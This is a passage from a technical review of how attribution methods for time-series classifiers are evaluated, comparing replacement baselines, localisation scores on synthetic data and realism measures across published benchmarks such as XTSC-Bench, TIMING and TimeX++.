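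Schlegel and Keim used small convolutional networks that classified the training series with 94% to 99% accuracy, and computed attributions for those same series. In each series, they first replaced the values with attribution scores above the 99th percentile, then lowered the threshold step by step until the predicted class changed or the threshold reached the 25th percentile. They counted the series whose predicted class changed. The table shows the share for three methods, including KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling.

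| Dataset and replacement | Saliency | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, zero, single steps | 48.4% | **56.3%** | 48.4% |
| FordA, abnormally low value, blocks | **58.0%** | 45.5% | 56.9% |
| FordB, zero, blocks | 94.2% | 42.8% | **95.5%** |
| FordB, random within range, blocks | 49.9% | 39.1% | **50.1%** |
| ElectricDevices, dataset maximum, single steps | 96.7% | 62.8% | **99.8%** |

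On FordA, occlusion scores best when the replacement values are zeros, but it scores clearly below the best method when they are abnormally low. Schlegel and Keim concluded that a single replacement rule is not enough to compare attribution methods.

In the full results for FordA, the nine single-step rules and the six methods other than occlusion give 54 counts of flipped series, all between 1,743 and 1,746 of 3,601. The smaller class makes up 48.7% of the training set, or about 1,754 series. On FordB, the most common count is 1,777 of 3,636, and the smaller class has about 1,774 series. The simplest explanation is that nearly every series of one class flipped and nearly every series of the other kept its prediction, regardless of the replacement value or which of the six methods chose the steps. If so, the test cannot distinguish good attributions from bad ones.

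Schlegel and Keim similarly suspected that their FordB network had learned a certain range of values for one class and assigned everything else to the other, more like an outlier detector than a classifier. In their experiment, at most 60% of predictions flipped on FordA, but the best results were above 95% on FordB and ElectricDevices. Baer and colleagues later wrote, incorrectly, that at most 60% flipped on most datasets.

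High flip rates are weak evidence for an attribution, because the evaluator can overwrite three quarters of a series before the prediction changes, and the flip count isn't compared with the count for another order. This may be why saliency did so well here, while the plain gradient scored at or below zero when Baer and colleagues compared the two orders on the same engine data. The networks also differed, so the metric may not be the only cause.

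In their benchmark, Mercier and colleagues kept the baseline at zero for the accuracy tests and varied the datasets and metrics instead. On FordA, integrated gradients had the best infidelity of the twelve methods, but it needed 70% of the time steps to restore 90% of the original predictions, while guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, needed 33%. The method with the best infidelity also differed between datasets: gradient times input on point anomalies, saliency on handwriting, GradientSHAP on heartbeats and occlusion on gestures. The gap between the best and the worst method ranged from 3.4% on FordA to 15.8% on the handwriting data. Rankings can thus change a good deal even when the baseline stays at zero, so a disagreement between two papers that used different baselines need not come from the baselines.

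### Zero against an average

A cleaner comparison changes only the replacement value. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, did this on six real datasets with a metric that they call cumulative prediction difference. It replaces the steps with the largest absolute scores one at a time and adds up every change in the output along the way:

$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1})\big\rVert_1,$$

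where $F$ is the vector of class probabilities and $x_k$ is the series after $k$ replacements. Higher is better. The sum prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it also rewards baselines that make the output jump about. If the confidence of a two-class model falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then returns to 0.9, the net change is 0 and the metric is 1.6.

The table shows part of their results. MIMIC-III contains intensive-care records, which the model uses to predict whether a patient will die. Boiler contains sensor data from heating boilers. TIMING is a variant of integrated gradients that keeps random stretches of the series unchanged. ContraLSP and TimeX++ learn which parts of a series to mask.

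| Method | MIMIC-III, average | MIMIC-III, zero | Boiler, average | Boiler, zero | Wafer, average | Wafer, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.250 | 0.597 | 1.259 | 1.578 | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.243 | 0.549 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.250 | 0.522 | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| ContraLSP | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.408 | 0.496 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
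| TimeX++ | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.208 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

On Wafer, the average and zero baselines give identical scores, as they should if "average" means the average of each z-normalised series, which is zero. On MIMIC-III, switching from the average to zero more than doubled the scores of the three leading methods, and TimeX++ overtook ContraLSP.

The size of TIMING's lead also depends on the baseline. With zeros, it beats the best competitor by 8.7% on MIMIC-III and by 110% on Boiler, the improvements Jang and colleagues emphasise. With averages, the lead disappears on MIMIC-III and shrinks to 66% on Boiler. TIMING scales the masked parts of a series down to zero when it computes its scores, so using the same baseline as the metric may explain some of its larger lead with zeros, but not all of it, because TIMING still wins clearly on Boiler with averages.

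*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* uses the same hospital records but different replacements. It treats a patient's history as a list of events, so one of its tests simply deletes the important events. Another replaces each reading with the training-set median for that variable, which the paper calls "marginal". Its main test uses the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable. Its scores on MIMIC-III and those from Jang and colleagues therefore measure the effects of different changes to the data.

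### Two measures of the same SHAP explanations

The preferred settings of an attribution method can also depend on the metric's baseline. SHAP needs its own replacement values, called the background, to calculate the effect of leaving out part of a series. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza et al., 2025) compared a background of zeros with the average training series, using five real datasets, four classifiers and eight ways of dividing a series into segments.

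Papadeas and colleagues judged the resulting attributions with two measures. InterpretTime overwrites important steps with draws from a distribution or with means, and they ran it with four such rules. AUC Difference replaces steps with values from an opposite-class series. To get that series, the evaluator averages the training series of each class and picks the average that the model scores lowest for the predicted class. The measure is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Because the replacement values deliberately carry class information, AUC Difference tests which steps distinguish the predicted class from that particular alternative.

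The background, the segments and the replacement rule made little difference in all but three combinations of dataset and classifier. On GunPoint, a dataset of recorded hand movements, attributions for the MiniRocket classifier scored better with the average background under AUC Difference but better with the zero background under InterpretTime.

That disagreement could have more than one cause. AUC Difference ranks steps by the absolute value of their scores, whereas InterpretTime ignores steps with negative scores, so the two measures do not overwrite the same steps. AUC Difference also replaces steps with class averages, which are probably similar to the average background, so it would favor that background.

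The results within InterpretTime are easier to interpret, because only the replacement values changed. For ResNet on light curves from the Kepler space telescope, the zero background scored better when the replacement was a global mean, and the average background scored better when it was a local mean. For MiniRocket on recordings of a weightlifting exercise, zero scored better under two of the four replacement rules and the average under the other two. Papadeas and colleagues suspect that InterpretTime is unstable here because they left out the training on noisy series that its original version requires. They left it out because the noise reduced the accuracy of classifiers that are not neural networks.

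### Zero, uniform and mean concept weights

In a recent test on brain recordings, changing the baseline did not change the conclusion. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* reports a deletion test of its classifier, ConceptTime, on Epilepsy, a seizure-detection dataset. The test replaces the concept weights of whole patches rather than the raw measurements, so it examines only the last stage of the model, which maps concepts to classes.

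The original version of the test replaced a patch's weights with zeros. Ranking patches by how closely each matches its nearest concept then gave an area under the accuracy curve of 0.804, where lower is better. With uniform weights, equal for all concepts, the area fell to 0.751, compared with 0.763 for GradientSHAP and 0.788 for a random order. With mean weights, the concept-based ranking and GradientSHAP also beat the random order.

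With uniform weights, the leads over the random order were small, at 0.037 and 0.025, and the areas suggest another class effect. About four fifths of the recordings in this dataset contain no seizure, so a classifier that always answered "no seizure" would be right about 80% of the time. The accuracy curves start at about 98%, but with uniform weights all three areas are below 0.80, so accuracy must drop below 80% at some point. This can happen only if the classifier reports seizures in recordings that contain none. Uniform weights apparently push some of its predictions towards "seizure".

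## Does a known generator make scores on synthetic data trustworthy?

The right baseline for FordA is unknown because nobody knows which of the 500 measurements in each series the network relies on. Synthetic data may only partly solve this problem. The experimenter chooses where to put the class signal and knows the process that generates the rest of the series, so a metric can replace time steps with fresh draws from that process. But rescaling can make these draws differ from the actual background, and the network may not use the signal as the experimenter intended.

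### How researchers plant a signal

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues set the pattern in 2020 with *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They generate series from a standard random process, then add a constant to a chosen block of time steps for one class and subtract it for the other. The ground-truth mask records the block's position. In its published assessment of the paper, NeurIPS welcomed such data as a kind of "unit test", a small check with a known answer, but also saw merit in the criticism that synthetic results do not necessarily carry over to real datasets.

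Later research groups mostly wrote their own generators. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, describes a Python package that replaces this repeated work. Each series is a sum,

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{n} + \mathbf{f},$$

where $\mathbf{n}$ is the background, such as Gaussian noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle, and $\mathbf{f}$ is the class pattern, which is zero outside its window. The package places the window, at random if the user wishes, and stores the mask for every series. It computes localisation scores but no faithfulness metrics, so a user who wants to compare the two needs a second library.

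### Localisation scores

Suppose a ten-step series has a planted level shift at steps 4 to 6, and an attribution assigns the steps scores of $(0, 0, 1, 6, 0, 5, 2, 0, 0, 0)$. The table applies the common localisation scores to this attribution.

| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance rank accuracy | share of the $K$ highest-scoring steps that lie in the mask, where $K$ is the size of the mask | 2/3 |
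| Relevance mass accuracy | sum of the scores inside the mask, divided by the sum of all scores | 11/14 = 0.79 |
| Pointing game | 1 if the highest-scoring step lies in the mask, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| AUC-ROC | chance that a random marked step outscores a random unmarked one, with ties counting half | 0.79 |
| AUC-PR | area under the curve of precision against recall | see below |

Precision is the share of selected steps that are in the mask, and recall is the share of steps in the mask that are selected. In the example, selecting all steps with a score of at least 5 gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. Lowering the threshold gradually traces out the precision-recall curve.

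Relevance mass accuracy makes sense only for non-negative attribution scores. If the scores inside the mask sum to 4 and those outside sum to −3, the formula gives 4 / (4 − 3) = 4, although the result is supposed to be a share between 0 and 1.

Chance also affects these scores. A random ranking has an expected rank accuracy equal to the share of marked steps, so a long pattern is easier to hit than a short one. Baer and colleagues correct for this in their synthetic experiment. If $P$ of $N$ steps carry the signal, their normalised score is

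$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - P/N}{1 - P/N}.$$

A random ranking then scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, an area of 0.64 becomes 0.40 if the pattern covers 40% of the series and 0.55 if it covers 20%.

### XTSC-Bench and its comparison of baselines

Höllig and colleagues built XTSC-Bench on the recipe from 2020. It contains 60 datasets with one channel and 60 with 50 channels, and every series has 50 steps. They combined six background processes, including independent noise, an autoregression and a noisy sine wave, with ten kinds of informative block. The blocks cover from less than 5% to more than 30% of the steps, and the position of some varies between series. For each dataset they trained a convolutional network and a small LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the series step by step. They evaluated explanations only for networks that were more than 90%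 accurate.

Höllig and colleagues measured faithfulness correlation with replacement values from the generator. Most methods scored similarly, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and feature occlusion. LEFTIST scored lowest. It divides a series into segments, replaces some of them and fits a simple model to the network's responses. They attribute the low scores to the simple model, which only approximates the network. LEFTIST also gives every step in a segment the same score, and it takes replacement values from a reference set, while the metric takes them from the generator. Either difference could also have lowered its correlation.

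In her thesis, Höllig adds that methods adapted to time series were slightly less faithful than the originals. The adaptation, temporal saliency rescaling, calculates the relevance of time steps and channels separately and then combines them.

Localisation depended much more on the data. On single-channel series, it was best for blocks that covered over 30% of the steps and worst for the rarest signals. Part of this decline would occur even with random rankings, because XTSC-Bench does not normalise its scores. A random ranking has an expected rank accuracy of 0.36 when 18 of 50 steps are marked, but only 0.04 when two are.

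The advice to use uniform draws on real data is based on these synthetic series, where uniform draws and the generator gave similar average scores. This shows that the two baselines agree, but not that either is correct. The comparison does not test which baseline's faithfulness scores agree best with the masks, although the masks were available for these series.

The type of signal may explain the agreement. Because the two classes differ by a constant, a network can separate them by summing the values in the informative block. If it does so, any two baselines with the same mean give the same expected drop. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, make the related criticism that a model can solve the 2020 recipe's task from a static property such as the mean of the series, whereas real tasks usually depend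 on the order of the values. They designed a synthetic dataset that requires the network to learn dependencies over time and combine at least two features.

Uniform draws are also closer to the background because the series are short. Fifty values of Gaussian noise typically span 4.5 standard deviations, and uniform draws over that range have a standard deviation $4.5/\sqrt{12} = 1.3$ times that of the noise. Over 500 steps, the length of a FordA series, the typical span is 6.1 standard deviations and the ratio rises to 1.75. The agreement in XTSC-Bench therefore only weakly supports uniform draws on longer series, even when the values are Gaussian.

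### Zeros against Gaussian draws on eight datasets

Baer and colleagues directly compared a faithfulness metric with the mask. Their eight synthetic datasets combine four patterns (level shift, pulse, sine wave and trend) with two kinds of class difference, against independent noise from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. In the four "Amplitude" datasets, the pattern covers 60 of the 150 steps and has height 1 in class 0 and height 2 in class 1. In the four "Length" datasets, the height is always 2, and the pattern lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

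They trained ResNet and InceptionTime on 1,000 series per dataset and computed attributions for 300 test series with the gradient, integrated gradients and feature occlusion. Accuracy was at least 90% except for InceptionTime on Amplitude-Pulse, where it was 72%. For the degradation score, they overwrote one step at a time, either with zero (the series mean) or with draws from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and stopped after as many steps as the pattern contains.

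The attributions were better localised against the mask for class 1 on seven of the eight datasets, but their degradation score was better for class 0 on six. The rank correlation between the two measures was weak throughout. It was lowest for the class with the weaker signal in Amplitude-Sine and highest for the class with the longer signal in Length-Sine.

The stopping rule complicates comparing classes in the Length datasets. Baer and colleagues overwrote 20% of each class 0 series but 40% of each class 1 series, and this difference alone can change the degradation score. The Amplitude datasets do not have this problem, yet the two measures also disagreed there.

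The results differ widely between baselines and between networks, but pooling them obscures this. The table lists the integrated gradients scores for class 0, then class 1.

| Dataset and network | Localisation (AUC-PR′) | Degradation score, zero | Degradation score, $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude-Trend, InceptionTime | 0.451 / 0.588 | −0.011 / 0.718 | 0.181 / 0.331 |
| Amplitude-Trend, ResNet | 0.074 / 0.278 | 0.446 / 0.051 | 0.391 / −0.020 |
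| Amplitude-Sine, ResNet | 0.170 / 0.262 | 0.778 / −0.067 | 0.551 / −0.072 |
| Length-Trend, InceptionTime | 0.208 / 0.306 | 0.066 / 0.404 | 0.259 / 0.135 |

On Amplitude-Trend with InceptionTime, the gap between the two classes' scores for integrated gradients is 0.73 with a baseline of zeros and 0.15 with a baseline of Gaussian draws. An evaluator who used only zeros would conclude that integrated gradients works very well for one class and not at all for the other. On Length-Trend, the baseline determines which class gets the better score.

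The ranking of the methods was steadier. With InceptionTime and scores averaged over the two classes, integrated gradients came first, feature occlusion second and the gradient third on all four sine and trend datasets with both baselines. On Length-Pulse, however, the three methods were within 0.006 of each other with Gaussian draws, while with zeros the gradient led integrated gradients by 0.330 to 0.280.

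ResNet and InceptionTime favoured opposite classes on Amplitude-Trend, whichever baseline Baer and colleagues used. One possible reason is that every series in these datasets contains a pattern. Overwriting the pattern leaves plain background, which belongs to neither class and was absent from the training data. If a network treats plain background as an extremely weak pattern, it will assign it to class 0, so removing the pattern from a class 0 series will hardly lower the network's confidence, even if the attribution is perfect. The InceptionTime scores with zeros fit this explanation, and the ResNet scores fit a network that assigns plain background to class 1.

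The same difficulty applies to XTSC-Bench, where one class has a raised block and the other a lowered one. Even if every value the generator supplies is realistic, a series without the signal is unlike the training data.

### How standardisation breaks the match

Baer and colleagues standardised the series after planting the patterns, so the background no longer follows $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ when the metric draws its replacement values.

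For a level shift of height $A$ over a share $p$ of the steps, the series has a mean of $pA$ and a variance of $1 + p(1-p)A^2$. With $A = 2$ and 60 of 150 steps, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is $1 + 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 4 = 1.96$, so the standard deviation is 1.4. Standardising turns the background into

$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(0,1) - 0.8}{1.4} \approx \mathcal{N}(-0.57,\ 0.71^2),$$

and moves the centre of the raised stretch from 2 to 0.86. Draws from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ are too high on average and have almost twice the variance of the background.

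The size of the error depends on the pattern and on the class:

| Pattern | Height | Steps | Background mean | Background standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 1 | 60 | −0.36 | 0.90 |
| Level shift | 2 | 60 | −0.57 | 0.71 |
| Level shift | 2 | 30 | −0.31 | 0.78 |
| Trend | 1 | 60 | −0.19 | 0.96 |
| Trend | 2 | 60 | −0.34 | 0.85 |
| Sine wave | 1 | 60 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Sine wave | 2 | 60 | 0 | 0.75 |

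A sine wave has a mean of zero over whole periods, so $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ draws have the right mean there, and their only error is that they spread too widely. For a level shift, both baselines in the experiment, zeros and $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ draws, leave part of the signal behind. Replacing the whole 60-step window with either one leaves it 0.57 above its surroundings, which is 40% of the original step.

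Standardisation also spreads information about the class beyond the mask. In Length-Level, the unmarked steps average about −0.31 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1, and these averages vary by only about 0.03 between series. A network could therefore tell the classes apart almost perfectly without using any marked steps. Both networks classified every test series correctly, but for class 1 the localisation score of integrated gradients was −0.101 with each network, which is worse than a random ranking. This result would make sense if the networks relied on the level of the unmarked steps, although they could also have used the length of the raised stretch.

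Drawing from the rescaled distribution, $\mathcal{N}(-0.57, 0.71^2)$, makes the replaced window match its surroundings. But the altered series then has a mean of −0.57 throughout, while every training series has a mean of 0, and the class can still be inferred from its level. Scaling all series with the same two constants, calculated once from the whole training set, works better because the background then has the same distribution in both classes, and fresh draws match it after the same rescaling.

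### What the mask proves

The argument for using the mask as the truth about a model is that if the planted pattern is the only difference between the classes, a network that classifies new series correctly must be using information from the pattern. Baer accepts this as a common working assumption but warns of shortcut learning, in which a network exploits unintended differences between the classes that the generation process introduced. The shifted background in Length-Level is one such difference.

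Turbé and colleagues object that a benchmark of this type assumes the model uses all of the planted signal and nothing outside it. Neither has to be true. A network that detects a level shift by its edges also uses the steps just outside it. In the ten-step series, a faithful attribution might give steps 3, 4, 6 and 7 the same score and all others zero. Its relevance mass accuracy would be only 0.5, because steps 3 and 7 lie outside the mask.

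Some signals have no specific location in time for a mask to mark. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi report in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* that attribution methods fail systematically when the class depends on a property such as the dominant frequency or the trend instead of a stretch of time. If a difference in frequency runs through the entire series, the mask has to cover every step, and any ranking of the steps then gets perfect rank accuracy.

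Low localisation scores are therefore ambiguous. The synthetic data in *AnchorMoE* include distractors and context offsets that were deliberately left out of the masks. On one of the four datasets, the plain gradient had an AUC-PR of 0.148, below the 0.199 of a random attribution, while integrated gradients scored 0.256. The gradient's low score could mean that it misrepresented the network or that the network relied on the unmarked context.

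High scores are more informative, but a method can achieve them without using the model. For a level shift of 2 in noise with a standard deviation of 1, ranking the time steps by value gives an AUC-ROC of 0.92. Evaluators can guard against this by including this ranking as a comparison, or by checking that the attribution changes when they randomise the network's weights.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes these benchmarks as testing only whether an explanation picks out features that are statistically associated with the target. It adds that they can validate a method only partially, since no set of synthetic data covers all realistic conditions. The mask records how the experimenter generated the data. It is evidence about the model only if separate evidence shows that the model uses the marked steps.

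### Models with planted weights

A stricter test uses a model built so that the correct explanation is known. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) does this for images by setting the weights of a convolutional network by hand and deriving the correct explanation from them. It argues that this is simpler than designing training data that would force a network to learn the intended rule, if such data are possible at all. However, the handmade network is less realistic, because trained networks are closer in complexity to the ones people use.

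Even when a model's weights are known, the correct attributions still depend on the baseline. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of hand-built models for testing attribution methods, defines even its ground-truth attributions relative to a baseline. This is necessary because, as in the four-step linear model, overwriting the same step can lower the output with one baseline and raise it with another. In a linear model, overwriting a step has the same effect with every baseline only if the step's weight is zero, in which case the output doesn't change.

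Baselines can therefore be tested on steps that a model is known to ignore. Suppose a hand-built detector outputs the highest average of any five consecutive values. The series contains a planted five-step bump that averages 2, and the rest is $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ noise whose five-step averages stay well below 2. The output then depends only on the bump, so overwriting 100 consecutive background steps should not change it.

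The mean passes this test because it produces averages of 0. Fresh draws from the generator almost always pass too, since the expected number of five-step averages above 2 is about 0.0004. For uniform draws on $[-3, 3]$, the expected number is about 0.3, so they sometimes create a false bump higher than the real one. The mean would fail with a detector of flat stretches because it is constant. Of the three baselines, only the correctly scaled generator works for both detectors.

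These results come from two artificial models with independent noise, and may not hold for trained networks or smoother backgrounds. No published study appears to compare the mean, uniform draws and a correctly scaled generator on the same series and check the results against ground truth. Höllig and colleagues compared all three but did not check them against ground truth. Baer and colleagues had the ground-truth masks but tested only zeros and Gaussian draws with the wrong scale. A study that did both would need little new material because XTSC-Bench already supplies the series, masks and trained networks.

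## Does keeping the altered series realistic solve the problem?

A more realistic replacement value keeps the altered series plausible, but it also restores more of the removed information because it has to agree with the values around it. Some researchers therefore look for better replacements, including ones that a trained model generates. Others change the classifier so that it can handle unrealistic replacements.

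### How much a realistic value restores

In the autoregressive series, replacing a single step with a realistic draw keeps about 90% of what the evaluator wanted to remove, because the step's variance given its two neighbours is only about 0.105.

In a linear model with weight $w_i$ at the removed step, the expected drop in output is then

$$w_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid \text{kept values}]\big).$$

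If the removed value is 1.8 and its neighbours are 1.8 and 1.6, the expected drop is $0.11\,w_i$, compared with $1.8\,w_i$ for a zero baseline. The evaluator would conclude that the step hardly matters, even if $w_i$ were the largest weight in the model. The realistic test measures what the step adds beyond its neighbours, which is reasonable to measure but differs from how much the model uses the step.

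The kept values determine less of what was removed when the gap is longer. In the middle of a gap of $2d - 1$ steps, the nearest kept values are $d$ steps away on each side. They determine a share $2\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)$ of the variance there, where $\rho = 0.9^d$.

| Length of the gap | Share of the middle value's variance that the kept values determine |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 90% |
| 5 steps | 69% |
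| 9 steps | 52% |
| 19 steps | 22% |
| 49 steps | 1% |

For this process, an evaluator who overwrites blocks of 50 steps can remove the information in them and keep the series realistic. This is not possible for every series. In a pure sine wave, a few kept values determine all the others, so a perfect fill-in would restore the original values in a gap of any length.

Planted patterns can also survive deletion. If the evaluator removes ten of the 20 steps in the raised stretch of the earlier example, a good fill-in model will use the other ten to restore the removed ones to the same height. The output of the model being explained will hardly change until most of the raised stretch has gone, so the early part of the deletion curve is of little use for judging the attribution.

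### Eleven baselines on images

Picard and colleagues tested eleven baselines for image classifiers on two conflicting goals, removing information and keeping the altered image realistic. The baselines included black, the average colour, two kinds of random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The researchers measured information removal by how far the classifier's logits shrank as the baseline covered more of the image, and realism by the altered image's distance from the nearest training image in the classifier's feature space.

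None of the eleven baselines did well at both removing information and keeping the image close to the training data. The ones that removed information most efficiently also moved the image furthest from that data.

The results also show that realistic inputs do not guarantee consistent rankings. With a ResNet50 classifier, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, because insertion starts from an image that consists entirely of the baseline. About 80% of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. Yet deletion ranked the attribution methods very differently depending on the baseline, while the insertion rankings stayed fairly stable. Picard and colleagues explain this stability as a side effect of insertion rewarding whichever method brings the image back towards the training data in the fewest steps, whatever the baseline. With a vision transformer,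 the insertion rankings were less stable.

They also argue against filling gaps with a generative model. In one example, a classifier recognises a husky only by the snow behind it. A faithful attribution highlights the snow, but when the evaluator removes it, the generative model fills the gap with snow again because the rest of the scene is snowy. If the evaluator removes the dog instead, the generative model may fill that space with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky". In another example, one attribution selected pixels at random and the other selected them in a more structured way. The generative model rebuilt much the same picture from both, so the two attributions would get almost the same deletion score.

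The same could happen with engine noise. If a network detects faults by the hum of a test bench, and the hum runs through the whole recording, a fill-in model will infer the hum from the kept steps and restore it in the gap. An attribution that correctly highlights the hum would then appear wrong.

### A baseline made for one model

Picard and colleagues' own proposal is to generate a baseline for each classifier. They look for an image that produces zeros in the classifier's penultimate layer, which feeds the final classification. To keep the image from looking too artificial, they fix the strength $r$ of each frequency at its average over the dataset and adjust only the phases $\varphi$:

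$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $f_\ell$ is the classifier up to the penultimate layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies back into an image. The result doesn't depend on the image under test, so it cannot restore what the evaluator removed.

In their plots, this baseline has a better trade-off than the other eleven. The comparison somewhat favours it, because an image that sets the penultimate layer's outputs to zero reduces the logits to the final layer's bias terms, and the removal measure gives better scores for smaller logits.

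The formula would work for a time series of fixed length, but three features of time series classification could weaken the result. With zeros in the penultimate layer, a two-class model whose constant terms are 0 and 1 still gives one class a probability of 73%, so the zeros do not make it neutral. In a fault detector, zeros in that layer may also be the normal sign of a healthy engine. And even if the generated series is realistic as a whole, inserting pieces of it into another recording will create jumps at the edges, as would inserting pieces from a separate run of a known generator.

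Picard and colleagues want a baseline that looks familiar to the model but favours no class. This is difficult with two-class data such as FordA. Every realistic engine recording comes from an engine that either has the fault or doesn't, so a fully realistic baseline would belong to one of the classes. A realistic, neutral baseline is easier to find for photographs, because most scenes contain none of the objects relevant to a given test.

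### Learned generators for time series

A learned generative baseline is the output of a model trained on real series to fill in missing stretches. In time series research, such models first appeared inside attribution methods. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, FIT, which replaces unobserved features with draws from a generator. The paper's own method, WinIT, uses a small recurrent network that takes a channel's past values and predicts a normal distribution for the next few. It then averages the classifier's output over three draws from this distribution.

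A generator that sees only the past restores less of what was removed than one that sees both sides of a gap. In the autoregression, the past explains 81% of the variance one step ahead but only 12% ten steps ahead. However, the series jumps where the gap ends, because the generator doesn't use the values that follow.

Leung and colleagues also recognised that removing one value leaves much of its information in the later values of the same channel. WinIT therefore removes whole stretches and takes a difference. If $i(S)_a^b$ is the change in the prediction at time $b$ when channel $S$ is missing from $a$ to $b$, the importance of the single step $a$ is

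$$I(S, a, b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b, \qquad a < b.$$

Their synthetic tests suggest that a generator helps only if the rest of the method is right. In one dataset, the label changes when a spike occurs, and in another it changes after a delay. FIT, which compares predictions only at the time of the observation, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.803 on the first dataset and 0.002 on the second. WinIT scored 1.000 and 0.996. DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method without a generator, scored 0.887 and 0.883.

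In their faithfulness tests on real data, Leung and colleagues used masking instead of the generator. They masked an important value and the later values in its channel, either to the end of the series or until the channel had moved by more than one standard deviation. Masking to the end removes the information thoroughly, but it favours attributions that highlight early steps, because masking from an early step removes more of the series. They found that the choice of masking rule could lead to very different conclusions about which method was best.

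Fill-in models have improved since then. *GenTS* (2026), a benchmark of generative models for time series, hid 20% of the values in series of 24 steps and drew 50 completions from each model. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into data in many small steps, were clearly the best, and CSDI led on most datasets. But the benchmark measures how well a model recovers the hidden values, whereas a faithfulness metric works only if those values stay hidden. CSDI may therefore be a poor choice for filling in single missing steps. Its ability to produce many plausible completions is more useful, especially for long gaps where the completions differ.

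### Measuring realism

Recent papers report numerical measures of realism. A kernel density estimate places a smooth bump of probability around each real series and adds up the bumps, so an altered series scores well if it lies where real series are dense. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole collections. With $x, x'$ drawn from the real series, $y, y'$ from the altered ones, and a similarity function $k$, it is

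$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)],$$

which is 0 when the two collections have the same distribution.

In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), Zheng, Liu and colleagues use both measures and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another distance between distributions. They present a new version of TimeX++, which learns a mask together with a generator that rebuilds a complete series around the kept steps. The table gives their results on SeqComb-UV, a synthetic dataset with 200 steps per series.

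| Replacement | Log density (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | MMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −90.1 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| Mean | −83.0 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Draws from the dataset | −100.1 | 0.498 | **0.009** |
| TimeX++ generator | **−57.9** | **0.060** | 0.078 |

Draws from the dataset are the most realistic replacement by one measure and the least realistic by the other two. Density estimates tend to give higher scores to smooth, average series. For 200 steps of independent noise with variance 1, a flat line at 0 has the highest density. Its log density is 100 higher than that of a typical real series, although the process never produces a flat line. MMD does not score the flat line highly in this way, but it compares collections, so it can miss an individual altered series that does not match its class. For example, exchanging every series for a real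 one from another class would leave the collection as realistic as before.

No measure of realism can establish faithfulness by itself. Replacing each value with itself keeps the series perfectly realistic, but every attribution, faithful or not, then gets a degradation score of 0.

The TimeX++ generator receives the entire original series along with the mask, and it is trained to preserve the classifier's prediction. It could therefore learn to add evidence for the class to the steps that the mask removes. A penalty keeps its output close to a version of the series in which those steps are filled with values drawn from the dataset, which limits this problem but may not prevent it.

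Zheng and colleagues also retrained TimeX++ without the penalty that keeps the generated series close to the data distribution. Its localisation score (AUC-PR) fell from 0.891 to 0.830 on one synthetic dataset, from 0.759 to 0.748 on another, and from 0.660 to 0.642 on heartbeats. The penalty therefore improved localisation, but by much less than the paper's emphasis on realism would suggest.

For its faithfulness test on real data, the TimeX++ paper returns to constants, replacing the top 10% of steps with an average or with zeros. On the Epilepsy recordings, averages reduced the classifier's AUROC, its chance of ranking a random seizure above a random non-seizure, to 0.845 for TimeX++ and 0.816 for the competing method Dynamask. Zeros reduced it to 0.355 and 0.361. A classifier without any information would score 0.5, so the zeros apparently pushed predictions towards the wrong class as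 well as removing evidence. Dynamask caused the larger drop with averages and TimeX++ the larger drop with zeros, although the spread between runs was large.

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) alters a series by editing its components instead of overwriting time steps. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series into a short list of active components and rebuilds the series from them. To test an explanation, it switches off the relevant components, rebuilds the series as $\tilde{x}^-$ and calculates $\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^-)\rVert_2^2$, where higher is better. The paper reports this score separately from realism, and methods with similar realism can differ in faithfulness. On one electricity dataset, TimeSAE and TimeX++ had almost the same MMD, 0.016 and 0.018, but faithfulness scores of 2.12 and 1.78.

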